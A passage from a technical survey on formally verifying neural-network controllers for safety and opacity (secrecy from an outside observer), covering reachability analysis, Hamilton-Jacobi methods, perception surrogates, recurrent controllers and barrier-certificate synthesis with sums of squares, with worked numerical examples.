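Sometimes it isn't possible to hide every secret run. In *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations*, Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose a property that requires only that at least one secret run produce the same outputs as a harmless run. In their example, a robot starts at q1 and wants to visit the secret place q2. The observer can't distinguish q1 from q3 or q2 from q4. If the robot goes from q1 to q2 and then to q4, no harmless route produces the same outputs, so the observer can tell that it visited q2. If it waits at q1 for one step before going to q2, its outputs match those of the harmless route q1, q3, q4.

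This property shows whether a route planner can keep the secret at all. It is too weak for an unverified controller, which might choose the revealing route, unless a supervisor blocks every secret run that has no twin.

For plants with random behaviour, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Approximate Opacity of Stochastic Control Systems*, require twins with at least a given probability λ:

P(the run has a twin within δ over n steps) ≥ λ for every start and every sequence of commands

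Their example has five states, A to E. A run starts in A, which is secret, or in B, which is not, and both have output 0.1. From A the plant moves to C with probability 0.9 and stays in A with probability 0.1. From B it always moves to another state. Two outputs of 0.1 in a row therefore reveal that the run began in A. A run from A avoids this with probability 0.9, so the system satisfies initial-state opacity with λ = 0.9. For current-state opacity, λ is 0.8 because the plant sometimes moves from B to D, which is also secret and has a unique output.

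Even here, a twin counts in full however unlikely it is, so a high λ does not replace a measure such as conditional entropy.

### What the checks cost in finite systems

Checking the safety of a finite system takes little computation, because a program can follow the transitions from the starting states, visiting each state only once. To check opacity, the program has to track the outside observer's estimates, which are sets of states, and a system with n states has 2ⁿ such sets. For initial-state or current-state opacity, Yin and Zamani's method takes time proportional to |U| · |X| · 2^|X|, where |U| is the number of inputs and |X| is the number of states. For infinite-step opacity, the time grows as |U| · |X|² · 4^|X|. With 20 states, 2^|X| is about a million and 4^|X| is about a trillion.

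For exact outputs, Balun and Masopust reduced the exponential part for infinite-step opacity to 2ⁿ. They also show how to convert each form of opacity into any other in polynomial time, so a good tool for one form is useful for all of them. The growth is still exponential, and checking any of these forms is PSPACE-complete if the observer can distinguish at least two kinds of event. Checking opacity therefore needs only a modest amount of memory, but a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other problems believed to be hard. According to Yin, the problem can become harder still when the plant has several interacting modules.

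Balun, Masopust and Osička (2023) show in *Speed Me up if You Can* that no algorithm for opacity can reduce the exponent from n to much less than n/2, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis is roughly that no method for solving logical puzzles is much faster in the worst case than trying every combination. For 40 states, the exponential part is about a trillion with known methods and could at best fall to about a million. The proof uses automata with an unlimited number of event types. For automata with only two, they rule out algorithms that avoid exponential growth, but do not establish the n/2 limit.

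These are worst cases, and a particular system may be much easier. In the five-state example of Liu, Yin and colleagues, the estimator's definition allows 2,144 combinations of true state and estimate, but only nine can occur.

Approximating a continuous plant with a grid can produce too many possible estimates to search. For the car, a grid with steps of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s has 24,321 points. A computer can quickly search these points for unsafe states, but there are 2^24,321 possible estimates, a number with more than 7,300 digits. Zhong and colleagues work directly with the continuous states instead.

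## Verifying the network itself when it sees only part of the state

To prove something about the learned controller itself, without a supervisor, a verifier usually computes reachable sets. The reachable set at step k contains every state the plant could be in after k steps, given any permitted start, disturbances and sensor errors. If none of the reachable sets up to step k overlaps the unsafe set, the plant is safe for k steps.

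Computing the reachable set exactly takes too long for most networks, so verifiers compute an over-approximation instead. This is a simpler set, often a box, that contains the whole reachable set and usually some states that the plant cannot reach. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set, and the proof is complete. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the plant cannot reach.

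### One step of the computation

The verifier repeats the same five operations for each time step:

1. Enclose the possible states in a set, beginning with the initial set.
2. Find every observation that the controller might receive in those states.
3. Bound the commands that the network can give in response to those observations.
4. Push the states and commands through the plant's equations to enclose the next states.
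5. Check the new set against the unsafe set and, if they do not overlap, start again from the new set.

The second operation is trivial if the controller sees the full state, but if part of the state is hidden, one state may produce many observations, and the verifier has to allow for all of them.

The third operation is the hardest. Li and colleagues explain how a verifier handles a ReLU unit whose input z may lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. It replaces the unit's bent graph with two straight lines, an upper bound u(z − l)/(u − l) and a lower bound αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier carries such lines back through all the layers to get upper and lower bounds on the command that are linear in the network's inputs. For their toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, with x between 0 and 1, these bounds are 3 + x and 3.

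A formula in x is more useful than a pair of numbers because the plant's next state depends on both x and the command.

### A case to work by hand

Suppose a controller tries to bring a plant to zero. The plant follows x′ = x + 0.1u, and the command is u = −x̂, where x̂ is an estimate of x that may be wrong by up to 0.2. A simple formula stands in for the network here. Writing the estimate as x + e, with e between −0.2 and 0.2, gives

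x′ = 0.9x − 0.1e

If |x| is at most r, then after one step it is at most

r′ = 0.9r + 0.02

Starting from r = 1, the bound falls to 0.92 after one step, 0.848 after two, about 0.48 after ten, and about 0.204 after fifty. It approaches 0.2 but never goes below it.

A cruder verifier might keep only the range of possible commands, without tracking how the command depends on x. It would then have to allow for a large positive x together with a large positive command, a combination that the controller never produces and a better verifier would exclude. Its bound would follow r′ = 1.1r + 0.02 and reach 2.9 after ten steps.

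No verifier can remove the remaining 0.2, because the plant can stay at x = 0.2. If the error is −0.2 at every step, the estimate is always 0, so the controller does nothing and the plant does not move. Raising the gain k in u = −kx̂ does not help, because the limit is 0.2 for every k up to 10 and larger for k above 10.

Even a controller that remembers every past estimate cannot do better. If one run starts at 0.2 with a constant error of −0.2 and another starts at −0.2 with a constant error of 0.2, the controller receives the same estimates in both and gives the same commands. The runs therefore stay 0.4 apart, and at every step at least one of them is 0.2 or more from zero. The designer has to keep the unsafe set more than 0.2 away from the target or use a better sensor. A supervisor that works from the same estimates needs this margin too.

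This example also has a guarantee that holds for any number of steps. When r is at least 0.2, 0.9r + 0.02 is no larger than r, so the states with |x| ≤ r form an invariant set. Such a set is much harder to find for a real network, and most of the tools below prove safety only for a fixed number of steps.

### Splitting the problem into smaller pieces

When bounds are too loose, branch-and-bound verifiers split the problem and bound each piece separately. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues apply this to the whole loop of network and plant. Their tool, CLIPPER, can split the initial set and the set of states at any later step. In two tests with the same number of pieces, splitting at later steps as well made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial set alone.

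CLIPPER was tested on twelve problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The properties in four of these are false. The table shows how long CLIPPER took to prove the other eight, alongside the results of CORA, the strongest older tool in the comparison.

| Problem | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
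| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 of 100 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Car driving to a goal | 4 | 1 of 500 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
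| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

The two navigation problems have the same plant and networks of the same size, but both tools needed far less time for the problem whose network had been trained to resist small disturbances of its input. Such training is therefore worth considering for any network that will later be verified.

CORA is faster on the car and the robot, probably because its shapes can have slanted sides and turn with the set of states. CLIPPER encloses the states in upright boxes, which fit badly when a turning vehicle rotates the set. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide. If that box is then turned by 45 degrees and enclosed again, the new box is twice as wide as the square, although the square has not grown.

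All of these controllers read the exact state, so the results apply only to vehicles with perfect sensors.

### Treating the sensor error as an opponent

A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe set to find every state from which the plant could enter it. The plant is safe if none of these is a permitted starting state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a set from states that must reach it. The verifier can safely overestimate the states that may reach an unsafe set and underestimate the states that must reach a goal set.

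In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply the backward approach to controllers with imperfect estimates. They combine the sensor, estimator, controller and plant into a single system whose only outside inputs are disturbances and estimation errors, and assume that an opponent chooses both.

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe set, with a negative value inside it. The value V(x, k) is the smallest distance that the opponent can force between step k and the end of the period. Leaving out disturbances and counting time in steps, it follows the rule

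V(x, k) = min( l(x), minₑ V(f(x, π(x + e)), k + 1) )

where π is the controller, f gives the plant's next state and e ranges over the permitted errors. At the last step, V equals l. A positive value means that the plant stays safe whatever errors occur. Lin and colleagues work in continuous time, where the rule becomes a partial differential equation, and solve it on a grid of states. Strictly speaking, this makes the result a calculation with some numerical error between grid points, unless someone also bounds that error.

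Their first test is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft is unsafe if it is 10 metres or more from the centreline. On a grid of about a million points, the calculation for 20 seconds of taxiing took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor.

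The permitted errors came from test images made with a flight simulator. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline, Lin and colleagues proved safety with bounds wide enough for 99.68% of the errors in those images. With bounds for 99.7%, the original controller failed verification, although other settings of its two steering parameters passed. If the network read one image a second and its errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain an error outside the 99.68% bounds. The proof would not cover those runs, though the aircraft would not necessarily leave the runway. Real errors, however, tend to cluster, because bad light lasts longer than one image.

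The second test involves a lunar rover with a neural controller that imitates a slower planning program. The rover estimates its position from camera images in the dark, and its possible error grows by 0.1 metres a second along each axis and 0.02 radians a second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues first used the verifier described by Li and colleagues to bound the network's commands at 100 million combinations of state and time, which took about 30 minutes. The backward calculation then took about 20 seconds. They used the results to derive a rule for when to switch on the lights, which lets the rover drive in the dark for long stretches without losing the guarantee.

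They also checked the planning program by simulating it 10,000 times from each grid point with random errors, but this missed many unsafe states. The one-dimensional example shows why. Independent random errors between −0.2 and 0.2 mostly cancel out and would typically leave the plant within about 0.03 of zero. Only errors that keep pushing in the same direction bring it to 0.2.

In a simpler test with one obstacle, an older tool called NNV 2.0 computed an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as their method's, and the gap generally widened as the period grew from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. NNV 2.0 took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took about 27 seconds on one graphics processor. However, a grid is practical only for a few state variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid over three variables has a million points, and a grid over the quadrotor's twelve has 10²⁴.

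### Replacing the camera with a model

A single error bound for all situations can be too pessimistic. Distance estimates from a camera may be accurate at close range and inaccurate far away, or have large errors only in poor light. To account for this, the verifier needs a description of which images each state can produce, but no formula gives this for a real camera.

Researchers therefore train a generative model to replace the camera in the proof. This perception surrogate takes a state and a few extra numbers, called latents, and produces an image. Because the surrogate is also a network, the verifier can bound the images it produces over a box of states and latents, then bound the controller's response to those images.

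*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this to the emergency-braking benchmark. A perception network estimates the distance to the obstacle from 32-by-32-pixel images, and a control network sets the braking command 20 times a second. The surrogate for the greyscale version is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. The new procedure resolved all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in the other 3,464.

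The network contributes little to most of the collisions. At full braking, the modelled car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. The same calculation for every speed shows that in nearly a third of the grid, no controller could stop the car in time.

The proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 1,030 of them for the cells that Cai, Fan and Bak had not resolved. Working backwards from the collision states was essential. The verifier carried the possible states forward to an intermediate step and then showed that none of them could still reach a collision, which settled 3,774 of the safe cells.

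The guarantee is the benchmark's only complete result, and it applies to a car that sees images from the surrogate, a GAN, instead of from its camera. Akinwande and colleagues point out that nothing formally connects the surrogate to the camera. The GAN does not closely match even the simulated camera. Its images score 0.449 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1. A smaller model that Akinwande and colleagues trained scores 0.713.

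They also built a surrogate for the colour version, with a similarity of 0.823. Its latents stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. A GAN's latents are random numbers, so a range of them doesn't correspond to any particular weather or time of day. With the colour surrogate, the procedure proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. After 550 hours, nearly all of the remaining 1,825 cells were still unanalysed, and a full proof might take about 3,600 hours.

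According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), the surrogate needs to match the camera only in what the controller responds to, not pixel by pixel. A wrongly drawn cloud does no harm if the command stays the same. This suggests a way to transfer the proof to the real system. If someone could show that the commands produced from the surrogate's images and the camera's images never differ by more than some small amount, the verifier could add that amount to the range of commands. In the one-dimensional example, a mismatch of up to 0.05 in the command would raise the limit from 0.2 to 0.25.

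However, nobody can check the mismatch in every state and every kind of weather. Measurements on sample images support at most a statistical claim, and only for conditions like those in the sample. Driving tests with a real camera provide separate evidence. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), which also uses a GAN as a surrogate, reports physical lane-following tests in which its controllers were considerably safer than earlier vision-based ones.

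An error bound is easier to audit than a surrogate. An inspector can record images at known positions, compare the estimates with the truth and see whether any error exceeds the bound. An inspector auditing a surrogate has to judge whether it produces the full variety of images that the camera would. A network that turns images into commands without estimating the state has no estimation error to bound, so a surrogate may be the only choice.

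### Controllers with memory

A drone controller that sees only positions can still work out the velocity if it remembers the previous position. Recurrent networks have this kind of memory. At each step, they read an observation and their memory, then produce a command and a new memory:

(u, m′) = r(y, m)

The literature calls m the network's hidden state, although the verifier has the rule that updates it. The value of m depends on every observation the controller has received so far, so the verifier has to enclose pairs (x, m) of plant state and memory. With six plant variables and 64 memory units, the sets have 70 dimensions.

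Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, show with a small network why simple boxes are often not enough. Its inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1. At each step, it computes

p = ReLU(b − a), q = ReLU(a + b), m′ = ReLU(p − q + m)

The memory m starts at 0, and the task is to prove that it is at most 2 after three steps. A box that bounds p between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and 2 allows p to be 1 while q is 0. The memory could then grow by 1 at every step, so its bound after three steps is 3. But b − a is never larger than a + b, so p is never larger than q and the memory always stays at 0.

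An exact method keeps the equations that link p and q. Hosseini and colleagues write the whole run as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, the whole-number variables record whether each ReLU unit is on or off. The total number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time can grow exponentially. They therefore compute the quick box bounds first, which determine in advance whether many of the units are on or off. In the example, these bounds show that a + b is never negative, so the unit that computes q is always on.

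Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide such questions for a fixed number of steps if the plant, the observations and the network consist of linear pieces. No algorithm can always decide them without a limit on the number of steps, as is also true for controllers that have no memory. A verifier can still prove some cases, for example by collecting the pairs reachable at each step until a step adds nothing new, at which point the collection is an invariant set. In tests on standard reinforcement-learning environments, their method was up to ten times faster than earlier ones for a fixed number of steps, and it also proved some properties for an unlimited number of steps.

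*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lets the user trade precision for less computation. Its exact sets need one binary variable for each ReLU unit that could be either on or off, counted at every time step. The user caps the number of these variables, and the method assigns them to the units where a straight-line approximation would lose the most precision, then approximates the rest. It measures this loss by the area between the approximation's lines, which is −lu/2 for an input between l and u. A unit with inputs from −1 to 1 scores 0.5, while one with inputs from −0.1 to 1 scores 0.05 and is a better candidate for approximation.

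Zhang and Xu also use a recurrent network as their model of the plant, so the proof depends on how closely that network matches the real plant. One of their examples is a position-and-velocity system like one axis of the drone, which is much simpler than a working drone. A network with ten memory units represents the whole loop. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing methods cannot effectively verify recurrent controllers. Methods that divide the memory into finitely many regions need exponentially more regions as the memory grows, and reachable sets become unmanageable over long runs. The paper proposes a probabilistic method instead.

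### Large networks and secrecy

More accurate perception can make safety harder to prove. Akinwande and colleagues ran their procedure for about ten hours on each of three perception networks for the colour braking benchmark. It proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, and 55 with a network of similar size that uses attention, the mechanism behind most current language models. It proved only 10 with the benchmark's original attention network, which has 1.73 million parameters and is still small by current standards. Yet this network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the other two. A manufacturer who insists on a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network, unless it uses a sandbox.

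Reachable sets also cannot prove that a controller keeps a secret. They show which states are possible at each step but not which states belong to the same run. Suppose an observer can see only whether a drone is on the left or the right. Flights from a secret start go left and then right, or right and then left. Flights from a harmless start stay on one side, which can be either left or right. At each step, both kinds of flight can be on either side, so their reachable outputs are identical. But after two steps, the observer can tell which kind of start the drone had, because only flights from the secret start change sides.

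Reachable sets can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out. If, at some step, every possible output from the secret initial states is more than δ away from every possible output from the harmless ones, then no secret run has a harmless run whose outputs stay within δ of its own.

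## Computing the safety and secrecy certificates in advance

To prove that a secret run and its twin stay close, a designer can treat the two as one larger system and look for an invariant set of pairs of states. A barrier function is a convenient way to describe an invariant set, whether of single states or of pairs. The designer computes this function from the model before the plant runs. The computation does not involve the learned controller, so the controller's size does not matter.

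### A barrier function for safety

*Control Closure Certificates* (2025) defines a barrier function B for a plant with transition function f by three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial set.
- B(x) > 0 for every x in the unsafe set.
- For every x with B(x) ≤ 0, there is a command u with B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0.

The plant starts where B is at most zero, and a suitable controller can always keep it there. It therefore never enters the unsafe set, where B is positive.

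In the car example by Zhong and colleagues, the right-hand edge of the road is at 7.5 m. For a car at position p that moves to the right at velocity v, a suitable function for this edge is

B(p, v) = p + v²/8 − 7.5

where v²/8 is the distance the car needs to stop at its maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared. At 4 m/s it needs 2 m, so B is zero at 5.5 m. One step of full braking takes the car from there to 5.88 m and 3.6 m/s. It now needs 1.62 m to stop, and B is still zero. A complete barrier function would also cover the left-hand edge and the speed limit.

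A designer may find a barrier function by any means, including guesswork, because the proof only requires checking that the function meets the conditions. *BarrierBench* (2025), for example, prompts language models to propose a barrier function and a controller together.

### Running the plant beside a copy of itself

Liu and Zamani (2021), in *Verification of Approximate Opacity via Barrier Certificates*, extend this method to secrecy. They define an augmented system whose states are pairs (x, x̂). Both halves of a pair follow the plant's equations, but each has its own command:

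(x, x̂) → (f(x, u), f(x̂, û))

The first state in each pair belongs to the real plant, and the second belongs to a copy that exists only in the calculation. If the designer forbids every pair whose outputs are too far apart, secrecy becomes a safety problem for the pairs.

Liu and Zamani check plants that may receive any command in the input set. Zhong and colleagues instead design the controller at the same time. They look for a barrier function B on states, an augmented barrier function B_O on pairs, and a set C(x) of permitted commands for each state x. Let S be the set of states with B(x) ≤ 0, and S_O the set of pairs with B_O(x, x̂) ≤ 0. Let D be the unsafe set, R₀ a set of starting pairs and R_d the set of forbidden pairs. The six conditions are:

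1. X₀ ⊆ S. Every initial state is in the invariant set.
2. D ∩ S = ∅. No unsafe state is in it.
3. R₀ ⊆ S_O. Every starting pair is in the invariant set of pairs.
4. R_d ∩ S_O = ∅. No forbidden pair is in it.
5. For every x in S and every u in C(x), f(x, u) is in S. No permitted command takes the plant out of S.
6. For every (x, x̂) in S_O and every u in C(x), there is a û in U such that (f(x, u), f(x̂, û)) is in S_O. Whatever permitted command the plant receives, the twin has a reply that keeps the pair in S_O.

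C(x) must contain at least one command, because otherwise a controller that never gives a command would satisfy conditions 5 and 6. The twin's reply must stay within the plant's input limits, but it need not be a command the controller would permit.

For initial-state opacity, the forbidden pairs are those whose outputs differ by δ or more:

R_d = {(x, x̂) : ‖h(x) − h(x̂)‖ ≥ δ}

In R₀, every secret start needs at least one partner, a non-secret start whose output is at most δ − ε away. The small margin ε is needed because R_d includes pairs exactly δ apart. For the car, Zhong and colleagues set ε to 0.01 m and take partners between 2.75 and 2.8 m or between 3.2 and 3.25 m.

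The theorem allows any ε from 0 to δ, but that range is too wide. With ε = 0.84 m, partners could be at most 0.1 m apart, so a secret start at 3.0 m would have none. The theorem's conditions would then cover only the secret starts that have partners. Anyone auditing such a proof should check directly that R₀ includes every secret start.

### Why the conditions are sufficient

Conditions 1, 2 and 5 make S an invariant set that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, so the plant is safe.

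For secrecy, every secret start x(0) is paired in R₀ with some non-secret start x̂(0), and by condition 3 the pair (x(0), x̂(0)) is in S_O. When the controller gives its first command, the twin has a reply, by condition 6, that keeps the next pair in S_O, and the same holds at every later step. By condition 4, the outputs in each of these pairs are less than δ apart, so the replies produce the twin run that initial-state opacity requires. A run from a non-secret start can serve as its own twin.

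For the car's starting position, a designer can find a suitable set of pairs by hand. The set of all pairs with equal velocities and positions at most 0.45 m apart is enough, because the twin can start at 2.75 m and copy every command.

Yet no polynomial is at most zero on exactly this set. Such a polynomial would be positive whenever the velocities differ, however slightly, so by continuity it would have to be zero throughout the set. But a polynomial that is zero for all equal velocities and small distances is also zero for equal velocities and large distances, which are outside the set. A method restricted to polynomials therefore needs a thicker set, in which the velocities can differ slightly and the twin corrects the difference with its own commands.

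### Hiding every visit to a secret place

For infinite-step opacity, the six conditions stay the same and only R₀ and R_d change. A pair is now forbidden if its outputs are at least δ apart or if both of its states are secret. Every initial state, secret or not, needs a partner, because a run that starts outside the secret set may enter it later. A non-secret initial state can be its own partner. In the car example, no run starts in the special-purpose lane, so Zhong and colleagues pair each initial state with itself. The twin separates from the car before the car enters the lane.

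The printed formula for the largest set of starting pairs contains a misprint. It lets the real car start anywhere from 2.7 to 3.7 m, although the initial set ends at 3.3 m. With an upper limit of 3.7 m, the pairs that Zhong and colleagues choose would leave out some of the starts that their theorem requires. Correcting the limit to 3.3 m removes this inconsistency.

These conditions are stricter than infinite-step opacity, which allows a different twin for each moment the observer might ask about. The conditions require a single twin that is never in the secret set at the same time as the plant.

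They can also reduce the usable space. A car whose twin stays to the left of the lane cannot go beyond 6.51 m, although the road is safe up to 7.5 m.

### From conditions to sums of squares

The six conditions cover infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check them one state at a time. Zhong and colleagues assume that the plant's equations and output function are polynomials and that polynomial inequalities describe all the sets. They search only for polynomial barrier functions. Each condition then holds if certain polynomials are never negative, and one way to prove this is to write each polynomial as a sum of squares.

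Some claims concern only part of the state space. Suppose the designer wants to show that p² ≤ 16 for every starting position of the car, that is, for p between 2.7 and 3.3. The product (p − 2.7)(3.3 − p) is non-negative on exactly this interval, and

16 − p² = 3(p − 2.7)(3.3 − p) + 2(p − 4.5)² + 2.23

All three terms on the right are non-negative for every starting position, so p² is at most 16. The number 3 is called a multiplier. A multiplier can also be a polynomial, provided it is a sum of squares.

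A similar calculation shows that a set is invariant. For the plant x′ = x + 0.1u with the controller u = −x, the next state is 0.9x. If B(x) = x² − 1, then B falls by x² − 0.81x² = 0.19x² in one step. This decrease is never negative, so the plant cannot leave the set where B is at most zero.

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀPz, where z is a list of products of the variables and P is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that vᵀPv is never negative for any vector v. Semidefinite solvers search for such matrices, but they can only handle constraints in which unknowns are not multiplied together. Here an unknown multiplier often multiplies an unknown barrier function, so Zhong and colleagues fix one, solve for the other, and alternate. This requires a pair of valid functions to start from.

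The printed constraints need correcting before use in software. If every multiplier is zero, the constraints for conditions 2, 4, 5 and 6 hold for any functions. For example, B(x) = −1 would pass as a barrier function, although its set S contains every unsafe state. A program must force the multipliers on the barrier functions to be positive and add a small margin on the unsafe set and the forbidden pairs.

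### The first sets

The first sets are ellipsoids, which a solver can find without alternating. For single states, the designer chooses a region of safe states with flat sides, each given by an inequality a·x ≤ 1. The solver then looks for a matrix Q and a controller u = Kx (in general, K may depend on x) such that

- the ellipsoid xᵀQ⁻¹x ≤ 1 lies inside the region, which holds if aQaᵀ ≤ 1 for each side;
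- the controller never takes the plant out of the ellipsoid.

The procedure does the same for pairs, with K now fixed for the real plant and a second formula for the twin's commands. Finally, it shrinks each ellipsoid by a factor, c₁ or c₂, until all the commands stay within the input limits.

For the car, the result is

Q = [40.155, −8.950; −8.950, 19.845]

with a semicolon between the rows, and c₁ = 1. The largest position in this ellipse is the square root of 40.155, about 6.34 m, and the largest speed is about 4.45 m/s. Both are within the safety limits. The ellipse is centred on zero, so the left-hand edge of the road at −6.5 m also limits how far it can extend to the right.

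The first set of pairs is much smaller, with c₂ = 0.57. The printed matrix implies that the car and its twin stay less than 0.6 m apart, but also that the car never gets beyond about 4.5 m. The car therefore cannot enter the special-purpose lane, so the secrecy guarantee is not useful because there is no visit to hide.

### Enlarging the sets

The next stage repeats three operations:

1. Keep the barrier functions and the formulas for the commands fixed, and solve for the multipliers.
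2. Keep the multipliers fixed, and solve for new barrier functions and formulas. The solver minimises a weighted sum of the traces of the two matrices that define the barrier functions, which tends to enlarge the sets. (The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.)
3. Check whether the new sets contain the required starting states and pairs. If they do, stop.

The new functions can have a higher degree than the quadratic formulas of the ellipsoids, so the sets can have more complicated shapes. For the car, Zhong and colleagues use degree 4 for both barrier functions, degree 6 for the car's command formula and degree 4 for the twin's. The procedure succeeded after seven rounds, but they do not report how long it took.

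They then simulated the car for 90 seconds. It started at 3 m and its twin at 2.77 m, so a single twin had to protect both the secret start and the visit to the lane. At each step, a program chose the command that best tracked a changing target position while keeping both barrier functions at or below zero. The car was in the lane from 10 to 30.5 seconds, and the twin stayed out of it. Between 60 and 82.5 seconds the target was outside the safe area, but the car stayed inside.

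The car reaches the lane in the simulation, which shows that the controller can do something useful. But the simulation covers only one start and one series of targets, so the general guarantee depends on the computed functions. Zhong and colleagues print these functions with small terms left out and don't print the multipliers. To repeat the proof, an auditor would need the full-precision functions and the multipliers, and would have to allow for rounding errors in the solver.

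A second example is a satellite that manoeuvres around a target, with four state variables and δ = 2 m. The procedure took five rounds, and 100 simulated runs of 50 steps met the requirements. However, the printed set of starting pairs for initial-state opacity is empty, because it places the satellite and its twin more than 4 m apart. This is probably a misprint, but readers cannot check this part of the result from the text. Zhong and colleagues' journal version, published in June 2025, presents only a vehicle case study.

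### Replacing the plant with a finite model

The main alternative is to approximate the plant by a finite model, called an abstraction, and apply the methods for finite systems. Yin, Zamani and Liu, who introduced the observation precision δ, place one grid over the states and another over the commands. If the grids are fine enough, a proof of opacity for the finite model also holds for the real plant.

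The method requires the plant to be incrementally stable. *Abstraction-Based Verification of Approximate Pre-Opacity for Control Systems* (2022), which applies it to secret intentions, states this requirement as

‖x(k) − x′(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x′(0)‖, k) + γ(largest difference between the commands)

for any two runs x and x′. The term β fades to zero as k grows, and γ is zero when the commands are equal. Two runs with the same commands must therefore converge, wherever they start. The car does not meet this requirement. If two cars receive the same commands but one is 0.1 m/s faster, they drift apart by another 0.1 m every second. A designer would first have to add a feedback loop that makes them converge.

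Grids also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas the number of coefficients in a polynomial of fixed degree grows more slowly. A polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients for a pair of cars, which has four variables in total, and 20,475 for a pair of quadrotors, which has 24. The solver also has to find the multipliers, so the quadrotor problem would still be very large. For systems made of many loosely coupled parts, Liu and colleagues reduce the work by computing barrier functions for the parts and combining them.

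A grid has the advantage of handling plants whose equations are not polynomials. Many robots have such equations because their motion depends on the sine and cosine of an angle. A designer can sometimes treat the sine s and the cosine c as extra state variables linked by s² + c² = 1. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) uses algebraic constraints of this kind to apply polynomial methods to such robots.

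### Securing safety first and secrecy afterwards

Mizoguchi and Ushio's two-stage method, which Zhong and colleagues criticise, is for plants with finitely many outputs. The first stage uses an abstraction to compute a safety controller, and the second removes the commands and transitions that would reveal the secret.

The first stage may discard options that the second stage needs. In the example of the bank and the crane, flights from the bank have to go north. If flights from the shop can safely go either way, the first stage might send them all south because that route is shorter. If only flights that the controller permits count as twins, flights from the bank then have no twin. The second stage can only remove options, so it has to ground the flights from the bank. A joint design could have kept the northern route open for the shop.

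Working in two stages can still be reasonable when a proven safety controller already exists and permits many commands in each state. The designer then only has to solve the secrecy part.

### When the search fails

If the solver finds no suitable functions, Zhong and colleagues suggest running more rounds or using higher-degree polynomials. They call a failed search inconclusive because a safe and secret controller may still exist.

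The restriction to sums of squares is part of the problem. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, for example, is never negative but is not a sum of squares. The alternating search can also get stuck, because each half holds the other half's last result fixed.

For safety alone, these are the main obstacles. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that a safe system always has a barrier function, though it need not be a polynomial. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial one exists for a class of randomly disturbed systems over a limited time, if they are safe with some margin. Even then, a designer who fails to find one of degree 4 does not know how high a degree to try next.

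For secrecy, there may be no suitable function of any kind, even if the system is opaque. Suppose drones from a bank fly to a crossing and then turn either north or south. Drones from two shops fly to the same crossing, but those from the first shop always turn north and those from the second always turn south. The observer cannot tell the three roofs apart. Every flight from the bank has a twin from one of the shops, so its starting point is secret. But condition 6 requires the twin's moves to be chosen step by step, so its shop must be fixed before the drone from the bank turns. Whichever shop is chosen, the twin cannot match one of the two turns. The method can still find a controller, but only one that makes every flight from the bank turn the same way.

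Liu and Zamani describe a second kind of function that can prove a leak. It reverses the roles in condition 6, so for each pair the real plant must have a command that lowers the function's value whatever the twin does. With suitable conditions on the boundary, the pair's outputs must eventually differ by more than δ. If this holds from every permitted starting pair, some secret run has no twin.

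This proves that the plant can reveal its secret if it receives the wrong commands. A controller that never gives those commands might still keep the secret, so the proof does not rule out a safe and secret controller.

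## Sandboxing an unverified controller whose starting state is secret

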